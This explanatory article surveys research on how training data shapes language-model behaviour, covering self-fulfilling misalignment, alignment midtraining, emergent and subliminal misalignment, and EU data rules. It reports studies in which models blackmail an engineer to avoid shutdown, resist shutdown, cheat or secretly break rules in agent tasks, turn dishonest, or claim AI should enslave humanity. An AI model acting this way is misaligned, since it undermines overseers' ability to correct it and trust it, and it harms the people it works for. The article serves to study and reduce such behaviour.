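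It did find that the model could complete a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article contained a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but a model that can complete an article from its opening sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about the subject.

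Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian propaganda site, Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce any of the site's articles. Meta may have filtered them out of the training data, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the wording.

A company can keep a chatbot from citing Pravda by blocking its sites in search. Blocking sites works less well for training data, because copies end up on other sites. Excluding every Chinese government and news site that Waight and colleagues could identify would still have left about seven in eight of the matching documents in CulturaX.

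## Training text about AI and how it changes a model's conduct

Developers train chatbots to answer as an AI assistant, and the web contains a lot of text about how AIs behave. Some of it is fiction in which a machine turns on its makers, and some is research on how a real system might deceive the people who run it. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. *Misaligned* behaviour is conduct that goes against what the developers intend, such as lying to avoid a shutdown.

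The idea follows fairly directly from how pretraining works. A model that learns to predict text also learns how characters of many kinds tend to act. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the most likely continuation depends partly on what AIs do in the training text. The mixture formula implies that text about AI can have much more influence than its share of the collection, because most other text has little bearing on how an AI would act.

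The term comes from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who used it in 2025. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the problem "pretty hypothetical". Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They credit Turner's essay and others by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers Janus and nostalgebraist.

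### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The models differed only in their text about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This was 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeats of the remaining text filled the gap.
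- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind in which an AI faces a similar choice. These documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

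| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that chose blindly would have scored 50%. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to that, and the stories of misbehaving AIs made no difference on the textbook questions, so this is weak evidence that such stories teach a model to prefer misbehaviour. The filtered model is better evidence, since removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions. The stories of well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which extended to questions that no document had covered.

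The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of the good stories' influence. If the AI in them never takes the misaligned option, they would need 80% of the influence on the answer to reduce the rate from 45% to 9%. That is plausible even at a share of 1%, because they describe almost the same situations as the questions and little else on the web does. But if the stories of misbehaving AIs had the same influence, they should have raised the rate to 89%. The formula can't explain why the good stories had so much more effect than the bad ones. One guess is that the words "AI assistant" suggest a helpful character, so stories about rogue machines seem less relevant to the prompt.

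Tice and colleagues conclude that developers will probably gain more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations, whereas many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it rejects it. Adding these documents to filtered data worked about as well as adding them to unfiltered data. Filtering may still be worthwhile for some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored.

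The added documents slightly lowered scores on tests of general ability. After post-training, the average across seven tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% to 47% for models with good stories added.

### Adding documents late, and what post-training changed

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried adding the documents only near the end of training. They used about 500 million tokens of them, a tenth of the original amount, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. In models that had not yet been post-trained, documents added later had a larger effect, whether good or bad. Other evidence also suggests that models are more affected by examples they saw recently.

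All the models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good stories throughout its training chose the misaligned option on 13.2% of article questions, compared with 15.2% for the model with good stories only in the extra stage. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the model with good stories throughout.

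Oddly, the model with good stories became slightly worse in post-training. Tice and colleagues suspect this is because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users with harmful requests, while the test was about AIs that deceive people or seek power. More surprisingly, the model that had trained on stories of misbehaving AIs from the beginning ended up better than the unfiltered model, though still worse than the one with good stories. One possible explanation is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But when the researchers added the bad stories only late in training, some of the harm survived post-training.

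Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers did only one run per condition, and chance may account for some of the smaller differences. The test is also a simple choice between two described actions, which is different from taking one of them during a long task. Models of this size can't carry out long tasks well enough to be tested on them.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three to reason, using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which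 a program rewards correct solutions to math and coding problems. None had safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

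The researchers then ran seven chat tests. One had the model continue real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deceptive replies, and another gave it a chance to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The model with good documents and the one with bad documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The model with good documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On all seven tests, both scored at least as well as the model without extra documents.

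In the agent tests, the models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on good documents did best on two of the tests and worst on another.

OpenAI has no firm explanation for the good results after training on bad examples. It suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour may draw a model's attention to the subject and so help it learn good conduct faster in later training. This is similar to the explanation for the odd result in the smaller model. Alternatively, the documents may have made the models better at recognising a test.

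The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the gap:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Synthetic text about AI | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when added late | About 340 million tokens |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | None |
| Later training | Example conversations and preferred answers, some about safety | Example answers and rewards for reasoning, none about safety |
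| Tests after that training | Questions with two options | The same questions, chats and agent tasks |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Both experiments found an effect on questions that resemble the documents, but only OpenAI tested the models in more realistic settings. Its result therefore limits how far the original finding extends but doesn't show that the finding was wrong.

### Documents that explain how a model should behave

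Two Anthropic studies from May 2026 used documents that discuss the principles a particular model is supposed to follow and the reasons for them, rather than documents that depict a series of fictional choices.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. In one spec, the model likes certain cheeses because they are affordable, and in the other because they are American. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable things when asked about art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

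The models were trained on identical conversations, so the conversations could not account for the difference in their values. The conversations were consistent with either explanation, and the earlier documents determined which one each model applied to new subjects. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations, so both stages of training contributed.

They also tried the method on a more serious problem, *agentic misalignment*. In this test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by causing harm, such as by leaking secrets. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. Both kinds of fine-tuning in the table below used only short conversations that followed the spec.

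| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning conversations to reach a similar result. But when the researchers gave Qwen3 up to 80,000 conversations with reasoning, fine-tuning alone did about as well. Documents may matter less to a developer who can do a lot of fine-tuning, although the results for both methods were so close to zero that this test could no longer distinguish them.

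Explanations also helped models apply rules correctly. When a spec listed only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop a shutdown in a fictional test scenario. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining and treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story. A related test about sabotage fits this account, as Claude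 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Researchers tried to change the model's default behaviour by training it on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the training significantly reduced misconduct on several tests. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

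The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a temptation very similar to those in the tests, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate dropped to about 3%. The most efficient data were conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved temptation examples.

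### Whether stories about evil AI caused the blackmail

Anthropic went further in a public statement about this research, attributing the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

The experiments don't establish this. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a May 2026 forum post named after a word for ideas that make themselves come true, points out that other explanations fit the same data. The model may have learned from stories about people who blackmail each other, and cast itself as an employee about to lose a job. The scenario also contains so many convenient details, such as evidence of the engineer's affair, that blackmail may be the obvious way to continue the plot. Or reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak tendency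 to seek power. In each case, training on many stories about admirable AIs could have overridden the original cause.

In the comments below the post, a defender of Anthropic replies that the stories are useful evidence. They changed what the model had learned from general text, and the change survived further training, so pretraining can plausibly affect this kind of behaviour. That seems right, but it supports a broader claim than the one Anthropic made. Showing that text about evil AI caused the blackmail would require removing that text, repeating the training and checking whether the blackmail stopped. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model comes closest to this test, but its blocklist also removed neutral text about AI, and the model is too small to test for blackmail.

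Some people took Anthropic's statement to mean that those who write about the dangers of AI are responsible for them. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, argues that anything one author writes is too small a share of the training data to matter much. The pretraining experiment supports this. Its synthetic documents came to about 5 billion tokens, roughly the length of 38,000 novels of 100,000 words, and even that much text about misbehaving AIs raised the rate on one set of questions by only 6 points. A few hundred planted documents can teach a model to respond to a rare phrase, but far more text already exists about how AIs behave. Developers have much more control than individual authors, since they can generate billions of tokens or filter out what others have written.

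### Why the experiments disagree

The tests differ in how closely they resemble the training documents. The blackmail scenario is fiction about an AI in a dilemma, as are many of the documents, while a coding task has much less in common with them. This may be why blackmail was one of the few tests in which OpenAI's model with good documents did better than the one with bad documents. A study of constitutional midtraining by Cho and colleagues (2026) fits this pattern. Models of 120 billion parameters trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control, even after later fine-tuning. But the effects were weaker when models had to resist pressure or resolve a conflict, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues note in their review of such studies in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026).

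The type of document probably matters more than the amount of text. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but 14 million tokens of stories were enough to change Claude's behaviour. OpenAI's documents were about various fictional AIs, whereas Anthropic's were mostly about how Claude, or an AI with Claude's values, thinks and why. No published experiment has compared both types using the same training and tests, so this remains an inference.

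Training documents can fail to change a model's conduct even when they are about the right model. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. Midtraining eventually helped on most tests, but the team first went many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

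The proportions within the team's synthetic data also mattered. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the team wrote many conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Almost every training example included a good reason to ask, so the model had little chance to learn when not to.

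Baines and colleagues most directly tested whether later training can override documents. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. One set of models trained on documents in which dispatchers follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and another on documents in which they choose the cheapest crew. Both sets then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

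The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. The other model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In ordinary conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so talking to it would not have revealed the change.

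The mixture formula may explain why so few examples were enough. The other 98% didn't show what to do when the charter and the price conflict, and the 164 fine-tuning examples that did all favoured the same side. A few careless examples of this sort in a developer's training data might therefore undo the effect of a very large set of documents.

Documents were also an unreliable substitute for demonstrations. In one version, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but only five of the charter's seven rules affected the choices in the examples. The other two appeared only in the documents. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control without charter documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two rules with general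 descriptions. These results partly contradict the hope that a model can learn principles from descriptions and apply them without demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning further weakened the effect of the charter documents. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, a 26-billion-parameter model trained on these documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written-out reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

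AI Futures Project expects later training to have the stronger influence in general, because developers spend a growing share of their computing power on it. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which documents saying that Claude often cheats made a model cheat more on a difficult task. Even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group also notes that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, regardless of what the web contains about robots.

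*Teaching Claude Why* complicates this view. Kutasov and colleagues took models that had and had not been trained on constitutional documents and gave them reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage, and all the models continued to improve. These rewards reinforced the same conduct as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding. OpenAI's rewards therefore did not reinforce what the model had learned about honesty, and they may have taught it other habits on coding tasks. The behaviour that later training rewards may matter as much as the amount of that training.

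Training on documents about AI made no consistent difference to how OpenAI's models acted as agents, even though those models had no safety training. Text about AI therefore does not always determine behaviour where safety training has left a gap.

Results can also depend on model size. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context, so that later training on harmful advice would do less damage in other contexts. This worked in a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion.

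## Small fine-tuning sets that change behaviour on unrelated inputs

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one subject can make it misbehave on others. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned a model on only a few thousand examples of flawed computer code, and it then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

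Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a training set that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes as 6,000 requests for Python coding help. In each example, the assistant's code had a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and the assistant gave no warning. The team then asked the fine-tuned model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

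Nature Asia's press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity.

As a control, the researchers used a dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained on it showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests. Insecure code alone therefore could not explain the effect, which also depended on whether the user had asked for it.

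Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated questions on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, and correct ones did not. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot by reading the data, had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

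The effect varies between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but described it as "far from universal" among 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health-advice answers were wrong, but with code it took 75%.

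Dubiński and colleagues got a different result when they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. On the standard questions, the models seemed well behaved even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The researchers then added an instruction to write the answer as Python text, which made each question look more like the training examples.

| Test | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
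|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| With Python instruction, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With Python instruction, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

They call this *conditional misalignment*. Some of it remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the examples.

The mixture formula suggests why the overall share was a poor guide. The ordinary conversations resembled the standard questions, so they would have the most influence on answers to those questions, while the insecure code would have the most influence on anything that looked like programming. This could also explain why Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment at 75%, since their secure code resembled the standard questions no more than the insecure code did. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

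Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Fish dishes containing something poisonous made up 20% of the set, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

Repairs can be similarly incomplete. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But when Dubiński and colleagues followed insecure code with 10,000 helpful conversations, models that passed the standard tests still misbehaved on prompts that looked like programming. They didn't try secure code, so Wang's method may have worked better than theirs, but finding out would require testing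 it with prompts that look like programming.

The original control has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gave misaligned answers when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

### Accidental patterns in ordinary post-training data

A dataset can have side effects even when it contains no bad answers. Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one thing, and each has quirks of wording and format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn these quirks as rules, and traces several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, to its published training data.

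| In the training data | What the model did |
|---|---|
| The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Wrote code in reply to formally worded questions about other things |
| 220 examples taught the model that Ai2 had made it | Sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models |
| In one mathematics dataset, 23% of questions used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of answers used a software tool | Pretended to use the tool more often when a question contained LaTeX |
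| About 250 examples rejected false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane | Denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |

The 220 examples about Ai2 were roughly 0.02% of the data. They probably had so much influence because little else in it dealt with who makes AI models.

These are cases of shortcut learning, like the pneumonia detector's reliance on the hospital, though the right answer here is often harder to define. Datasets with examples of when to contradict people rarely include examples of when not to. To check that the examples about inventors caused the false denials, Murray and colleagues varied the number of these examples and retrained the model. Removing them reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples of accepting true claims. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

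Patterns in training data can also distort test scores. Rewording 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data made the model's answers 70% shorter and reduced its accuracy by 14%. The rewording hardly affected Qwen2, which was trained on different data.

Commercial models have similar faults. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The cause may well be in the training data, but outsiders can't trace it without access to that data.

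### A search for surprising side effects

Researchers had found most known side effects by accident or designed them by hand, one at a time. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Software proposed datasets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a model of 1.7 billion parameters on each, and measured whether the chosen behaviour became more common. The software favoured datasets that looked like normal post-training data and whose effects other AI models failed to predict.

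The search produced 9,119 candidate fine-tuning sets, and 6,575 of them still showed the effect when a stronger model judged the answers. One set consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

Most of the effects also appeared in models other than the small one. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets had a measurable effect on all five, as did 53% of the datasets that were hardest to predict. However, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

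They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose the likely effect of each from the list of eight. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 attempts. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. With that many attempts, chance typically shifts the result by about 4 points, so the participants probably had some ability to predict side effects, but not much.

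OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Part of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which was correct for 67% of them. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the model scored 57%, the human readers 21% and random guessing 12.5%.

These figures don't measure how often experts would misjudge an ordinary dataset, because the search favoured examples that were hard to predict. But side effects also occur in real products. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest.

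### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In their basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

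Skills can pass from one model to another in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then fine-tuned a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting as the same model. A toy model with two parameters, u and v, shows how that could work. Its output for numbers is u + v, its preference for cats is v, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises v to 1, which also raises its output for numbers to 1. A student that starts from the same point and is trained only to match that output will move both parameters equally, to 0.5 each. Its preference for cats therefore rises to 0.5, although it was trained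 only on numbers. In a student with different internal connections, where the preference for cats is u − v, the same training leaves that preference at 0.

Tests on larger models mostly support this explanation. *Beyond Owls* found no transfer of letter counting to a student from a different model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to transfer three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions, and the largest gain was 1.3 percentage points.

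But a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models, most with 160 million parameters. They counted a trial as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any of the control students did.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Successful trials | Median gain in successful trials |
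|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was thus real but usually weak, and a smaller study could easily have missed it.

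Tang and colleagues also investigated what in the numbers carried the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in one model family, but only 5% to 36% in another. So the frequencies of different numbers can carry part of the preference, even though they mean nothing to a human reader.

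### What reading a dataset can miss

One problem these findings raise for developers is that some training examples look harmless individually but suggest something together. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on several of these studies, describes a dataset of someone's favourite soup, composer and other favourites, which matched Adolf Hitler's. The data would have passed a thorough safety audit, but a model trained on it began to identify as Hitler.

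Other patterns, such as frequent use of the word "elucidate" in coding questions, are visible only in counts across a whole collection. Even counts may not reveal subliminal learning, because someone would have to know which numbers a model without the trait would have produced.

Reading the training data is still useful for finding wrong or malicious answers, but it isn't enough without tests of the trained model. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that these tests should include questions that resemble each part of the training data. Looking inside the model may also help. Wang and colleagues found that an internal signal linked to misalignment rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests.

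### A change of character

Researchers disagree about why training on one subject changes behaviour on others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that post-training selects the assistant's character from the many that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. On this view, each training example is evidence about the sort of character who would give that answer.

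Suppose a malicious character is initially a thousand times less likely than an honest one. The malicious character writes insecure code 80% of the time, and the honest one does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 80/5 = 16, so after three examples it is about four times as likely as the honest one. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it and the odds would hardly have changed, which matches the result of the original control.

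The same reasoning implies a threshold for the share of insecure examples. Each secure example multiplies the odds by 20/95, or about 0.21, so with these invented rates the two kinds of example cancel out when 36% are insecure. The real threshold would depend on how clearly each answer distinguishes the characters.

Evidence from models' internal activity also favours this account. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity into simpler features. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so the feature was at least partly a cause of the misalignment.

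Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible for the misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. That fits the evidence that documents about AI behaviour can affect how an assistant acts.

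### Ordinary generalisation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that there is no need to suppose a change of character. On their view, a model that learns to give bad answers to some prompts will also give them to similar prompts. To measure similarity, they recorded the original model's internal activity on each test prompt and compared it with the average for the training prompts:

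distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. The nearer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. They also found that they could predict a model's scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand.

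Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and fine-tuning on the code versions caused on average 52.5% less misalignment on ordinary questions. This suggests that the effect depends on more than what an answer reveals about its author.

The researchers then compared the fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave harmful answers whatever the distance from the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.08 between harmfulness and distance. For the fine-tuned models the average was −0.75, so answers tended to be less harmful further from that data. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a general evil character. The averages support this, but one of the four models, OLMo, showed about the same correlation in both cases.

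The evidence on conditional misalignment also counts against a complete change of character. A model that is harmless in the context of a road trip and harmful in the context of a fishing trip has not become evil in general. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it has learned different characters for different contexts, which is consistent with the persona account but makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary generalisation. Chunky post-training favours ordinary generalisation more clearly, because it is hard to think of a character who would say that 5 + 8 is not 13 and then give 13 as the answer. Marks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case and attribute it to the model poorly combining conflicting evidence about the assistant.

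Similarity to the training data doesn't easily explain why training a model on bad car advice leads it to suggest bank robbery rather than just give more bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers a partial answer. Models can learn to misbehave on only one subject, but this requires an extra penalty in training. General misbehaviour gives a lower loss and survives disturbances better, so training tends towards it. This doesn't decide between the two accounts, because a general tendency to misbehave could be either a character or just a simple rule that the model has learned.

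The two accounts may answer different questions. The features that Wang and Vetter found help explain what kind of behaviour appears, while Li's distances help explain which prompts bring it out. Neither explains subliminal learning well, since a list of numbers has no obvious connection to a love of cats, and the effect's strong dependence on a shared starting model points to an explanation in how the parameters are connected. Ye and colleagues propose using their collection of datasets to test both accounts, which so far rest on a few dozen examples.

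## Laws on what training data must represent and disclose

A small fine-tuning set can change a model in ways that its developer misses, and people outside the company usually can't inspect the data. The European Union will soon require the data used to develop some AI systems to be representative, and it already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. California also requires a summary, and China regulates which text developers may use.

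### Representative data for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 10 covers *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train, validate and test such a system must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", judged against the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and reflect the particular setting of use, including its geography.

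These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a week beforehand. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment did not change the test of representativeness. No developer has to meet it yet, so no regulator or court has had to decide what counts as "sufficiently" representative.

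The test suits a system with one purpose. Suppose a company sells a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays from Polish emergency departments. That purpose defines the deployment distribution well enough for an auditor to compare it with the training data by age, scanner type and disease rate. Training data made up of portable X-rays of very sick American inpatients would clearly fail the test.

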